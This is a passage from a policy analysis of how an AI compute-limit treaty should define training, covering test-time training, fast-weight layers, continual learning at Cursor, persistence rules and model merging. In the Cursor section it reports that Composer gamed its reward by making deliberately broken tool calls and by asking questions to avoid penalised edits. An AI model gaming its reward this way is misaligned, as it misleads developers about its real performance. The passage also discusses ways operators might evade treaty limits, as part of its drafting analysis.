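The remaining option is to lower the training limits and leave scaffolds unregulated. If scaffolds improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, the Strict Threshold would have to fall from 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²³ FLOP to have the same effect. If they match a twentyfold increase, it would have to fall to 5 × 10²² FLOP. Scher and colleagues already favour cautious limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. Lowering the limits is the easiest option to enforce, but it affects only new models. People could keep building better scaffolds for existing ones, including models as capable as Astra.

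The parties would therefore need a way to restrict an existing model if better scaffolds made it dangerous. The technical body could regularly retest the strongest models with the best available harnesses, but a poor result would not be enough to show that a model is safe. Agrawal and colleagues, for example, cut GPT-5 Mini's AIME score from 76% to 10% by mixing harmless trivia into its instructions.

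Drafters would do better to leave the definition of training as it is and add a separate duty to report large optimization runs. The duty could apply to any automated process that repeatedly runs an AI, scores the results and revises text or code for later use, if the process takes more than 10²² FLOP. With a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, that much compute would process 50 billion tokens, about a thousand times as many as in the $18 run. Governments would get warning of very large efforts, but small ones would remain legal and largely invisible.

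## Models whose weights change while they answer

Some systems train while answering a request, which researchers call test-time training. They build practice examples from the question, take gradient steps on them, answer, and then discard the changed weights. The weight-update test clearly covers this, but by the same reasoning, ordinary use of some popular models can also count as training.

### Training on one question

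*Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the method to work by Sun and colleagues in 2020 on recognising objects in damaged images. Their program rotated each test image, adjusted the model's weights to predict the rotation, and then used the updated model to classify the image. The adjustment needed no human labels because the program had applied the rotation itself.

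Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, applied the idea to language models and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a forerunner of the ARC-AGI-3 games. Each ARC puzzle shows between two and seven pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and asks for the grid that completes another pair. For each puzzle, the system works as follows:

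1. It sets aside one of the example pairs and treats it as a practice question, with the remaining pairs as examples. It repeats this for the other pairs.
2. It flips, rotates and recolours the grids to make up to 250 practice questions.
3. It trains a new LoRA adapter on these questions, going through them twice.
4. The adapted model answers several transformed versions of the real puzzle. Software reverses the transformations and takes a vote.
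5. The next puzzle starts from the original model with a fresh adapter.

On 400 puzzles, this raised an 8-billion-weight Llama model's score from 18.3% to 47.1%, though some of the gain came from the voting. Combining it with other researchers' systems brought the score to about 62%, close to the human average of 60.2%. Reasoning models have since done better, and the same comparison lists OpenAI's o3 at 82.8%.

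The method also helped with language. On 27 kinds of reasoning task, the model scored 50.5% with ten examples in its prompt and 57.8% when it also trained on them. But its accuracy at evaluating logical expressions fell from 85.7% to 80.4%.

A hundred puzzles took about 12 hours on one A100, an older Nvidia chip, or about seven minutes per puzzle. Each puzzle used at most 1.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The system would have to solve about 75,000 puzzles to reach the draft treaty's Monitored Threshold of 10²² FLOP.

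Others had used the technique on ARC before. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) describes a system with test-time fine-tuning that helped its developers win a 2023 competition. By the end of 2024, test-time training had become a dominant approach among entries based on language models, according to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024). Some entrants fine-tuned all the weights instead of an adapter, so they can't argue that the original model stayed frozen.

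### Spending $500 on one problem

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, TTT-Discover, that uses much more computation per question. It applies reinforcement learning to a single problem whose solutions a program can score, such as making a piece of code run faster. The model is gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with a rank-32 adapter. In each of 50 steps, the model makes 512 attempts, many of which start from promising earlier solutions, and the training program then updates the adapter.

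Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average reward, but here only the best solution matters. TTT-Discover therefore gives an attempt with reward R the weight

w = exp(βR) / mean(exp(βR))

where the mean covers attempts from the same starting point. If two attempts earn rewards of 1 and 2, and β is 3, their weights are 0.09 and 1.91. A larger β would favour the better attempt even more.

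The researchers compared the result with the best of 25,600 independent attempts by the same model with frozen weights:

| Problem | Frozen weights | TTT-Discover | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380906 | 0.380876 | 0.380924 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.51004 | 1.50287 | 1.50314 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9344 | 0.9591 | 0.9610 |
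| TriMul code on an H100, in microseconds | 5,390 | 1,161 | 1,371 |
| MLA-Decode code on an AMD chip, in microseconds | 2,286 | 1,669 | 1,654 |

TTT-Discover beat the frozen model on all five problems and set records on three of them. The comparison overstates the effect of changing the weights, because the frozen model started every attempt from scratch while TTT-Discover could build on earlier solutions. OpenEvolve, which reuses solutions but keeps the weights frozen, also did worse than TTT-Discover on all three mathematics problems, but its prompts grew so long that many attempts ran out of space. The weight updates probably helped, though these experiments don't show by how much.

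Yuksekgonul and colleagues estimate a cost of about $500 per problem, assuming 19,000 tokens per attempt. At that length, the attempts total 486 million tokens. The model uses about 5 billion weights per token, so generating the attempts takes about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and training the adapter on them takes another 10¹⁹. The Monitored Threshold is nearly 700 times higher than the total of 1.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

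Both definitions of training cover TTT-Discover because an optimizer adjusts an adapter. An operator might ask for an exemption on the grounds that the update is ephemeral, meaning that the operator discards the adapter afterwards. But the faster code or better proof survives, so exempting all ephemeral updates would let an operator keep the benefits of the training. Whether persistence could still determine which updates are exempt matters most for models that keep learning in service.

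### Reading a document by gradient descent

The systems above train in a separate stage before they answer. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes a model, TTT-E2E, that trains as it reads. The model has direct access to only about the last 8,000 tokens and can retain older information only in its weights. After every thousand tokens, it measures how well it predicted them and takes a gradient step to predict them better. It does the same with text it generates.

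The updates change only the weights of the multilayer perceptrons in the last quarter of the network. Multilayer perceptrons are the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. The researchers added a second, fixed perceptron beside each updated one to protect what the model had already learned. They also trained the starting weights for this use by running the gradient steps on practice texts and choosing starting values that gave low errors after the updates.

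On texts of 128,000 tokens, a 3-billion-weight version of TTT-E2E predicted the next token slightly better than an ordinary transformer that could look back at the whole text, and it processed the text 2.7 times faster. But it was poor at recalling details, finding a hidden pass-key in 6% of such texts, compared with 99% for the ordinary transformer. Training was also 3.4 times slower on short texts, so developers still need to improve the method before using it in large models.

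Processing a 128,000-token text takes 128 gradient steps and about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, roughly 1.5 times the compute needed without updating the weights. This is a tiny amount of compute, but every long document a user submits causes weight updates through a backward pass, so under the weight-update test, a company that offered this model to the public would be training it all day.

### Layers that rewrite a matrix at every token

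Several released models do something similar at every token, though with much simpler arithmetic. Some of their layers contain a matrix S that works as a small memory. For each token, the layer computes a key k and a value v, as an attention layer does. It changes S so that multiplying S by k gives something closer to v, instead of adding k and v to a growing cache. The layer reads the memory by multiplying S by a query. Because S changes quickly, researchers call its entries fast weights.

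The layer measures its error as half the squared distance between what S returns and what it should return:

L = ½‖Sk − v‖²

The entry of S in row i and column j affects only the i-th component of Sk, and does so in proportion to kⱼ. The gradient for that entry is therefore the i-th component of the error, Sk − v, multiplied by kⱼ. For the whole matrix this gives

∇L = (Sk − v)kᵀ

and a gradient step with learning rate β is

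S ← S − β(Sk − v)kᵀ

This is the delta rule. Suppose that S has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), k is (0.6, 0.8), v is (1, 2) and β is 0.5. Multiplying S by k gives (0.6, 0.8), so the error is (−0.4, −1.2). Multiplying the error by kᵀ gives a matrix with rows (−0.24, −0.32) and (−0.72, −0.96). Subtracting half of this from S leaves

S = [1.12, 0.16; 0.36, 1.48]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The same key now returns (0.8, 1.4), exactly halfway from the old output to the target, and L has fallen from 0.8 to 0.2.

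This is the same kind of calculation that changed a single weight from 3 to 3.8 at the start. The main difference is that the layer computes k, v and β from each token, using other weights that stay fixed, whereas in ordinary training the developer supplies the examples and the learning rate.

### Which released models do this

Alibaba's Qwen models use a version called Gated DeltaNet, which also shrinks the old contents of S before each update so that the layer can forget. Qwen's model card for Qwen3.8-27B lists 64 layers in a repeating pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one attention layer, so 48 of the 64 have fast weights. Qwen's 2.4-trillion-parameter flagship uses the same pattern, with 69 Gated DeltaNet layers out of 92. The earlier Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 30 such layers out of 40, according to its model card, and the Hugging Face article *Qwen3.5* traces the design to a predecessor,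 Qwen3-Next. Tandon and colleagues name Kimi Linear, from another developer, as a large-scale test of Gated DeltaNet.

The dimensions on the model cards imply that the matrices in Qwen3.8-27B hold about 38 million numbers in total, equal to 0.14% of the model's parameter count, and that those in the flagship hold about 145 million. Each model rewrites all of these numbers at every token, but the updates take only about 0.3% of the smaller model's arithmetic.

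If these numbers count as weights, serving a Qwen model counts as training. The flagship model uses 95 billion weights per token, so a 1,000-token exchange takes 1.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. A service handling a billion such exchanges a day would pass the Monitored Threshold in about 75 minutes and the Strict Post-training Threshold of 10²³ FLOP in about half a day. A competitor whose model had only attention layers could serve the same customers without any limit.

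The MIRI draft's narrower wording does not clearly avoid this result, because S specifies how information moves through a network, the delta rule is a gradient-based method, and each step reduces a measured error. The extension suggested for soft prompts and trained caches would count any stored numbers that a system reuses, so it would make the problem worse unless it included an exception.

Operators would have good arguments for an exception. S isn't in the model's file, and it ordinarily starts empty with each conversation. mattbucci explains in *Qwen3.8 27B AWQ*, a set of notes on running a compressed copy of the 27-billion-parameter model, that the software keeps a separate state for each concurrent request. Two users can therefore share one set of registered weights while each conversation has its own version of S, as it would have its own activations. Akyürek and colleagues also distinguish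 their method from related work that treats such a state as a set of parameters.

These arguments apply almost as well to TTT-E2E, which also starts each text from the same weights. But the numbers it changes belong to ordinary network layers and would be weights in any other model. They account for 88 million of the 760 million weights in one version, or nearly 12%.

### Whether reading a prompt is already a weight update

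Some researchers have argued that ordinary transformers also learn by gradient descent when they read examples in a prompt. The simplest version of the argument uses attention without its exponentials, which is called linear attention. Start with S at zero and take one gradient step, with a learning rate of 1, on the errors for all the keys and values in the prompt. The result is

S = Σ vⱼkⱼᵀ

and multiplying it by a query q gives

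Sq = Σ (kⱼ·q)vⱼ

which is also the output of linear attention. Software can store S and update it token by token, or work directly from the keys and values. Either way, the layer returns what a model trained for one step would return. Von Oswald and colleagues (2023) used this correspondence to argue that transformers can learn from a prompt by gradient descent. Their construction assumed linear attention and simple regression problems, in which the task is to fit a formula to numbers.

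Dherin and colleagues (2025) developed an argument that doesn't need linear attention. Let a be the output of an attention layer for a token on its own, and a + d its output when the same token follows a prompt. The next layer multiplies this by a weight matrix W. As long as a isn't zero,

W(a + d) = (W + ΔW)a, where ΔW = (Wd)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

so the prompt has the same effect on this token as a change to W. The change has rank 1, like the smallest LoRA adapter.

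The algebra is correct, but it is weak evidence of learning. The same formula describes anything that alters the input to a layer, including a spelling mistake. ΔW also depends on a, so each token needs a different ΔW, and no computer has to calculate or store any of them. The experimental evidence is also mixed. Akyürek and colleagues cite studies in which learning from a prompt did not resemble standard learning algorithms. In their own tests on language tasks, training the model on ten examples raised its score 7.3 points above what it achieved by reading them, which suggests that the two processes are not interchangeable in practice.

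The theory matters to treaty drafters mainly as a warning about wording. A definition that included any process "equivalent to" a weight update would cover every prompt, so the treaty has to refer to numbers that a computer actually stores and changes.

### Networks that write adapters

A network can also produce new weights without a gradient step. Text-to-LoRA (2025), from Sakana AI, takes a written description of a task and outputs a LoRA adapter for it in one forward pass. Tandon and colleagues trace systems in which one network sets another's weights, called fast weight programmers, to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1992.

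Training the generator counts as training under either definition, but using it is harder to classify. The user's model gains weights, so the weight-update test covers this step if added weights count as updates. The MIRI draft probably doesn't cover it, because nothing is optimized when the adapter is produced. A steering vector computed by subtraction is also produced without optimization, but a generated adapter can make a much larger change.

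The computation that matters happened earlier, when the developer trained the generator. It would make sense to treat the generator like a verifier or router and add its training compute to the total of any model that uses its adapters. Otherwise, a developer could do a large training run on the generator and then pass the results to other models through adapters, whose generation would count as inference.

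### Defining weights without a declared architecture

A definition that inspectors could apply to any system, whatever the operator called its parts, would be harder to evade. The obvious candidates all fail on at least one of these cases:

| Possible definition of weights | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| Numbers in the model's file | Leaves out separate adapters and trained caches |
| Numbers that multiply activations | Includes S and the keys in an ordinary attention cache |
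| Numbers that a gradient step changes | Includes S but leaves out generated adapters |
| Numbers that stay the same between requests | Stops covering weights once an operator changes them between requests |

Better drafting would not fully solve this, because there is no sharp boundary between the architectures. Tandon and colleagues show that one learning framework yields DeltaNet, linear attention or ordinary attention, depending on the model inside the layer and the point at which it takes the gradient. They add that even networks with common gating layers, which multiply one set of activations by another, can count as fast weight programmers. Any purely mathematical distinction between weights and activations will therefore probably either count ordinary inference as training or leave out something that works like training.

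The practical alternative is to make operators declare an architecture by registering the starting value of every stored number and the code that may change any of them during a request. If each conversation started from the registered values, and only the registered code changed them, the treaty could count the computation for each conversation separately instead of adding up the whole service. A million-token conversation with the Qwen flagship takes about 1.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, less than 1/50,000 of the Monitored Threshold. A TTT-Discover run would also stay below the threshold at its present size, but one 700 times larger would need approval. To stop operators from splitting such a run into small pieces, the rule should count all requests that work on the same problem as a single request.

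Inspectors could check a declaration by hashing the starting values and rerunning chosen conversations, since the same text and code should produce the same S, apart from rounding. They would also have to check that the operator did not carry S over to later conversations. Carrying it over is easy to do in software. Digisensus' *Looping transformers on the most popular open-source models* describes experiments on two Qwen models in which engineers routinely saved and restored the running memory of the Gated DeltaNet layers.

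Qwen publishes its layer patterns, but declaration would require developers of closed models to show inspectors designs that they now keep secret from competitors.

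## Deployed models that keep learning

Test-time training normally ends by restoring the original weights, so an inspector can still compare the model with a registered copy. If a company instead saves the changes and serves the next user from the updated model, the registered copy soon goes out of date. The company behind Cursor, a programming application, has described doing this several times a day. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and renamed the application Grok Build on 30 November.

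### How Cursor updated its models

Cursor's Tab model suggests an edit whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and the programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. In September 2025 it handled more than 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the user will accept, showing a suggestion earns on average

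0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by showing only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance.

The training program uses these rewards to estimate how to change the weights, but the estimate is valid only for the version of the model that made the suggestions. So after each update, Cursor had to deploy the new version and collect fresh data, which took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and rejected fewer.

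In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a similar process for Composer, a model that writes and edits code on request:

1. Cursor serves the current version and records how users respond.
2. It collects billions of tokens from these interactions and turns the responses into rewards.
3. The training program calculates changes to all the model's weights and applies them.
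4. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, it deploys the new version, and the cycle starts again.

Each update cycle took about five hours. The company reported that, in a comparison on live users, edits by the updated Composer 1.5 stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These figures suggest steady, modest improvement.

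The model also learned to exploit the reward. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Composer later began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed and corrected both problems, but they show that a model's behaviour can change in unplanned ways between inspections. At one cycle every five hours, a model that passed inspection on Monday could have been through more than thirty updates by the following Monday.

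### Why new training erases old abilities

Learning from a few examples at a time is harder than learning from billions of tokens, because new training can erase what a model already knows. Researchers have studied this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since 1989. The model with a single weight shows the cause. Training moved its weight towards 5, so that the input 2 would give 10. If it then trains only on an example in which the input 1 should give 3, the weight moves to 3, and the input 2 gives 6 again. Training on both examples together moves the weight to a compromise of 4.6. A large network has enough weights to fit both examples, but a gradient computed only from the new example contains no information about the old one.

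The usual remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes old training data with the new. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, point out that replay becomes less practical as a model gains experience, because there is more old data to mix in.

They tried changing very few weights instead. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, they replaced part of one layer with a pool of a million memory slots, of which each token uses only a small number. For each batch of new text, the training program gives every slot the score

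(slot's share of the batch's memory use) × log((B + 1) / (b + 1))

where B is the number of batches of ordinary text kept for comparison and b is the number of those that use the slot. With B = 1,000, a slot that every ordinary batch uses scores zero, because log 1 is zero. For a slot that none of them uses, the logarithm is about 6.9. The program then changes only the 500 slots with the highest scores, or about half a million numbers.

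The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time and then tested it on other questions. Its score fell by 11%, compared with 71% after training with LoRA and 89% after full fine-tuning. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds similar memory layers to models that have already finished pre-training and also reports little forgetting. Both projects mainly tested whether a model could store facts, which is easier than learning a new skill.

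### Models that write their own lessons

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, had a model produce its own training material. Their method, SEAL, asks the model to list the implications of a passage and then trains a LoRA adapter on the passage and the list. The researchers call the list a self-edit. In an outer loop of reinforcement learning, the model earns a reward for self-edits that make the updated model better at answering questions about the passage. They tested a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, which could not see the passages while it answered:

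| Training material | After one passage | After 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passages only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passages and the model's own lists, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passages and lists by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passages and the model's own lists, after reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The model had learned to write training material, called self-edits, that taught it slightly more than material written by a much larger model. But when the researchers updated it on one passage after another, it gradually got worse at questions about the earlier ones. The method is also slow, because scoring each self-edit requires fine-tuning and testing a copy of the model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. Two rounds of 50 passages, with five self-edits per passage, require 500 trials, which take about four to six hours if run one after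 another.

Google researchers Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) propose a more radical design in *Nested Learning*. They observe that a transformer's attention layers adapt to every token, while its other layers never change after training. Their model, Hope, adds layers that update at rates in between; one might change every thousand tokens, for instance, and another every million. The fast layers adapt quickly but soon forget, while the slow ones hold knowledge for longer. The researchers report promising results on tasks such as learning a new language, and argue for models that "do not rely on test/training phase". Neither the developer nor an inspector could identify a point when such a model's training ended.

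### Continual learning by late 2026

Transformer quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who expected a satisfying solution to continual learning in 2026. It also quotes sceptics who thought larger models with frozen weights would do well enough without continual learning. According to *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, by mid-2026 laboratories were using 30% to 50% of their compute for inference and learning almost nothing from it.

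The clearest successes were in narrow fields. In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) tested continual learning on five years of maintenance data from the engineering company Bosch. The models had to learn about 25 product configurations as each entered production, without getting worse at earlier ones. Continual learning reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with methods such as ordinary fine-tuning.

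In November 2026, researchers at six American universities reported that a model with 27 billion weights had edited its own weights without any training software. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that the best gain was from 57.2% to 63.8% on mathematics problems. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate, and the newspaper found no independent replication. The weight-update test covers these edits. The MIRI draft probably covers them too, because the model could test an edit up to 20 times before submitting it, which makes the process a search for better parameters.

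Cursor's case shows that a company can retrain one shared model every few hours when users supply plenty of quick feedback. None of these results shows a large general model learning lasting skills from individual conversations without losing other skills. Frequent retraining of a shared model is the more immediate problem for a treaty drafted now.

### When a training run has no end

The weight-update test covers every Cursor cycle, since each changes all the model's weights. But the MIRI draft sets its limits for a "training run", and it is unclear what counts as one here. It could be a single optimizer step, one cycle, all the cycles between two named versions, or everything since the base model's first random weights. Cursor could not file the advance report that the draft requires, because its users would not yet have produced the data and the process would have no planned end. If inspectors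 approved each cycle separately, Cursor would have to submit about 1,750 applications a year for this one service.

Cursor's posts do not give the compute used in each update cycle. This example assumes about 10²⁰ FLOP, enough to train a model that uses 17 billion weights per token on a billion tokens. If the updates count as one run, with one update every five hours, the total passes the Monitored Threshold of 10²² FLOP after about 21 days, the Strict Post-training Threshold of 10²³ after about 208 days, and 10²⁴ after 5.7 years. If each update counts as a separate run, the service never passes any of these limits, however long it continues.

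These totals leave out the compute used to serve the conversations. Including it would raise them by a third and shorten the 208 days to 156. The rule suggested for reinforcement learning counts data generated "for a training run", but Cursor's conversations serve both customers and training. A fair compromise would count only the conversations that the developer trains on.

### Three ways to add up the updates

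A treaty could add up computation by model lineage, by time window or by developer. In the example, the choice matters as follows:

| What the treaty adds together | Passes 10²² FLOP | Passes 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, as each update is a separate run | Never | Never |
| All updates in the model's lineage | After 21 days | After 208 days |
| Updates in the past 30 days | After 21 days | Never |
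| Updates in the past year | After 21 days | After 208 days |
| All training by the developer | After 21 days or sooner | After 208 days or sooner |

A lineage consists of a model and all the earlier versions whose weights it started from. It tracks how capability accumulates, even if the model passes from one company to another. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says that both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 started from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot. A Cursor executive quoted in The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that Cursor put its own share of the compute for Composer 2.5 at 85%. Cursor's training therefore used about three times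 as much compute as the base model's for Composer 2, and nearly six times as much for Composer 2.5.

A developer can get around a lineage's limit by starting a new lineage. This can be ordinary product development, as when Cursor and SpaceX's AI division trained Grok 4.7 on a new base model larger than Grok 4.6's. But a developer near the limit could go back to an old checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) with a low total and train it on the best conversations from the newer version, which is a form of distillation. The treaty could prevent this by making the restarted model inherit the running total of any of the developer's own models whose outputs it trains on.

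If the limit on training compute applied to a time window, a service could keep updating its model indefinitely, provided it did so slowly enough. The window should be rolling, because a calendar-year limit would let a developer use one year's allowance in December and the next in January. Even a rolling limit of 10²³ FLOP a year would allow 10²⁴ FLOP over ten years, so a window is a better measure of how fast a model is trained than of how much it has gained.

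Counting by developer would stop a company from dividing its work among many models, but it would also add together unrelated models, such as one for translation and one for coding. Changes in ownership would complicate the count further. Cursor and SpaceX's AI division released Grok 4.5, their first joint model, before the purchase of Cursor was complete, according to Engadget's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*. Counting by developer would have meant dividing that training between the two companies, or counting it twice, and then combining their totals a few weeks later.

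Lineage seems the best basis for the limit, with a rolling window for regular reports. A continually updated model would then have to stop training when its lineage reached the limit, unless the technical body granted an exception. This would be strict for a model whose updates mostly keep up with users' habits. But if the total reset automatically, a developer could exceed the limit by waiting for the reset.

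### Persistence as the line between training and inference

A persistence test would count a weight change as training only if somebody saves it for later use. Zweiger and colleagues already make this distinction, describing SEAL's updates as persistent and test-time training as temporary. The test would exempt the adapters that Akyürek and colleagues trained for a single puzzle, and the Qwen layers that reset with each conversation. It would still cover Cursor's updates, and any others that become part of the model users receive next.

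The first difficulty is that the operator decides when a session ends. An agent might work on one project for weeks and adjust its weights throughout. If it used 10²⁰ FLOP every five hours, it would reach 10²³ FLOP in 208 days without saving an update for another session. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks, so long sessions may become common even among operators who aren't trying to evade the treaty. The treaty could count any change that lasts longer than a day as saved, but an operator could then end each session after 23 hours and pass what the agent had learned to the next session as text.

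Adapters saved for individual users cause the opposite problem, because they persist but are usually tiny. Suppose a service trains a LoRA adapter for each of 100 million users, on 10,000 tokens a day, with a base model of 8 billion weights. Each adapter takes 3.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a day, and the whole service takes 3.2 × 10²² FLOP a day, more than three times the Monitored Threshold. Yet after a year, each adapter has received only about 1/85,000 of that threshold. Cursor was also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. Each would start from a shared model that had already been trained extensively, so its total should include that training.

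The third difficulty is that an operator can discard the weights and keep what they produced, such as the faster code from TTT-Discover. Discarded updates can also improve the model itself. During SEAL's reinforcement learning, the program discards each trial adapter but uses its score to decide which self-edits the model should learn to write. A treaty that ignored discarded updates would miss most of this work. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a self-edit so broadly that it can change the weights, the model's behaviour at inference or the scaffold. An operator could therefore train temporary weights and keep the resulting improvements in a scaffold that no training limit covers.

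### What a persistence clause would specify

These difficulties are easier to handle if persistence determines which computations the treaty adds together, and not whether a computation is training at all. A discarded update would count only towards the total for its own session, while a saved one would also count towards every model that later started from it. A session that lasted 208 days would then reach the limit just as a series of saved updates would, and millions of small adapters would each have their own total. A workable clause would specify:

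1. **The numbers it covers.** These should include any stored numbers that an optimizer adjusts, whether they are in the model's file, an adapter or a cache.
2. **The end of a session.** A session ends only when every such number returns to its registered value. Sessions that work on the same problem count as one.
3. **What passes to later models.** Any saved copy carries its running total with it. If an operator merges an adapter into a shared model, the adapter's total goes with it.
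4. **Discarded work.** Discarded updates and rejected versions count towards a later model if their scores or outputs help to train it.
5. **Records.** The operator keeps a hash and a running total for each saved version, along with the data and code needed to repeat the update.

The records would give inspectors a chain of versions to check instead of a single reference copy. They could rerun one update from the version before it and see whether they got nearly the same weights. By MIRI's calculation for sixteen H100 chips, repeating an update of 10²⁰ FLOP would take less than two hours. However, the operator would have to keep users' conversations long enough for the check, which could conflict with promises to delete them. Inspectors would also need to use the conversations without seeing customers' private code.

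Inspectors could not prove that an operator had deleted temporary weights, because a copy on an undeclared machine would leave no trace in later sessions on the declared servers.

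## Weights that change without learning, through quantization, pruning and merging

Developers often change a model's weights without teaching it anything. They round the weights to save memory (quantization), delete those that matter least (pruning), or combine the weights of several models (merging). The weight-update test counts all three as training. Counting rounding and deletion is harmless because they take very little compute. Merging also takes very little compute, but it can combine the results of many separate training runs, so a limit on compute can fail to cover it.

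### Rounding weights

Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, which allow 65,536 values, while four bits allow only 16. To quantize a group of weights to four bits, a program chooses a step size, divides each weight by it and stores the nearest whole number from −8 to 7. With a step of 0.1, a weight of 0.337 becomes 3, and the model then uses 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. A model with 70 billion weights shrinks from 140 gigabytes to about 35, so it fits on one H100 chip instead of two.

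The conversion takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations, at three per weight. It usually makes the model slightly worse, but the same chips can then serve more users or run more attempts at a problem.

More careful methods use calibration data, a small set of sample texts. GPTQ rounds a layer's weights a few at a time and adjusts the rest to compensate for the error. AWQ, the method behind the compressed Qwen model mentioned earlier, tests several ways of rescaling the weights before rounding and keeps the one that best preserves the layer's outputs. Running a 70-billion-weight model on 250,000 tokens of sample text takes about 3.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The MIRI draft's definition of training arguably covers these methods, because they search for weights that give a smaller error and the draft does not specify what an optimization has to be for. An operator could argue that the methods are only meant to copy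 the original model.

Quantization-aware training is training in the full sense. The forward pass uses rounded weights while the optimizer adjusts a more precise copy, so the model learns to work despite the rounding. An operator could not reduce the reported compute total by using four-bit arithmetic, because Scher and colleagues count either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

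Each of these methods changes the hash of the model's file. An inspector could repeat the conversion from the registered original and compare the results if the operator kept the settings and any sample texts.

### Deleting weights and editing facts

The simplest kind of pruning sets the smallest weights to zero. With a cut-off of 0.1, the weights (0.8, −0.05, 0.3, 0.01) become (0.8, 0, 0.3, 0). Pruning usually reduces accuracy somewhat, and developers often train the model further to recover it, which counts as training under either definition.

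Deleting weights can occasionally improve a model. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) removed one layer from a 13-billion-weight mathematics model and raised its score on problems in Japanese from 8% to 10%, a gain of about five problems in 250.

Researchers can also edit a single fact. ROME, a method that Meng and colleagues published in 2022, treats a weight matrix W as a memory that returns a value v for a key k, much as the fast-weight layers in Qwen models do. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the program finds the key for the tower, uses gradient descent to find a value that makes the model answer "Rome", and changes the matrix so that Wk equals v. In simplified form, the change is

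W ← W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / ‖k‖²

Both definitions cover this, because the program optimizes v and writes the result into the weights. For a model with 6 billion weights, 25 gradient steps on 500 tokens each would take about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. The Monitored Threshold of 10²² FLOP is about 22 million times higher.

### Averaging and adding models

The simplest merge is a weighted average of two models' weights, θ₁ and θ₂:

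θ_merged = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

where λ sets the share of the first model. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, attribute a more flexible method, task arithmetic, to work by Ilharco and colleagues published in 2023. It first calculates what fine-tuning changed, called the task vector:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_base

It then adds the task vectors of several models to the base:

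θ_merged = θ_base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

Suppose a base model has the weights (1.0, 2.0, 3.0), a version trained on mathematics has (1.4, 2.0, 2.7), and a version trained on Japanese has (1.0, 2.6, 3.1). Their differences from the base, called task vectors, are (0.4, 0, −0.3) and (0, 0.6, 0.1). Adding both to the base gives (1.4, 2.6, 2.8), while averaging the two fine-tuned models gives (1.2, 2.3, 2.9), which halves both changes. Subtracting a task vector should remove what it added, so a developer might use the same arithmetic to weaken a model's safety training.

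The two versions change the third weight in opposite directions, and such conflicts can make the merged model worse. The TIES method discards the smallest changes, compares the total increase with the total decrease for each weight, and averages only the changes in the larger direction. Here it would drop the 0.1 and keep the −0.3. Another method, DARE, deletes changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. All these methods normally need models fine-tuned from the same base.

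Averaging two 70-billion-weight models takes two multiplications and one addition per weight, or about 2 × 10¹¹ operations. Either model uses about as many operations to process one and a half tokens. The Monitored Threshold is nearly 50 billion times higher than the total for averaging.

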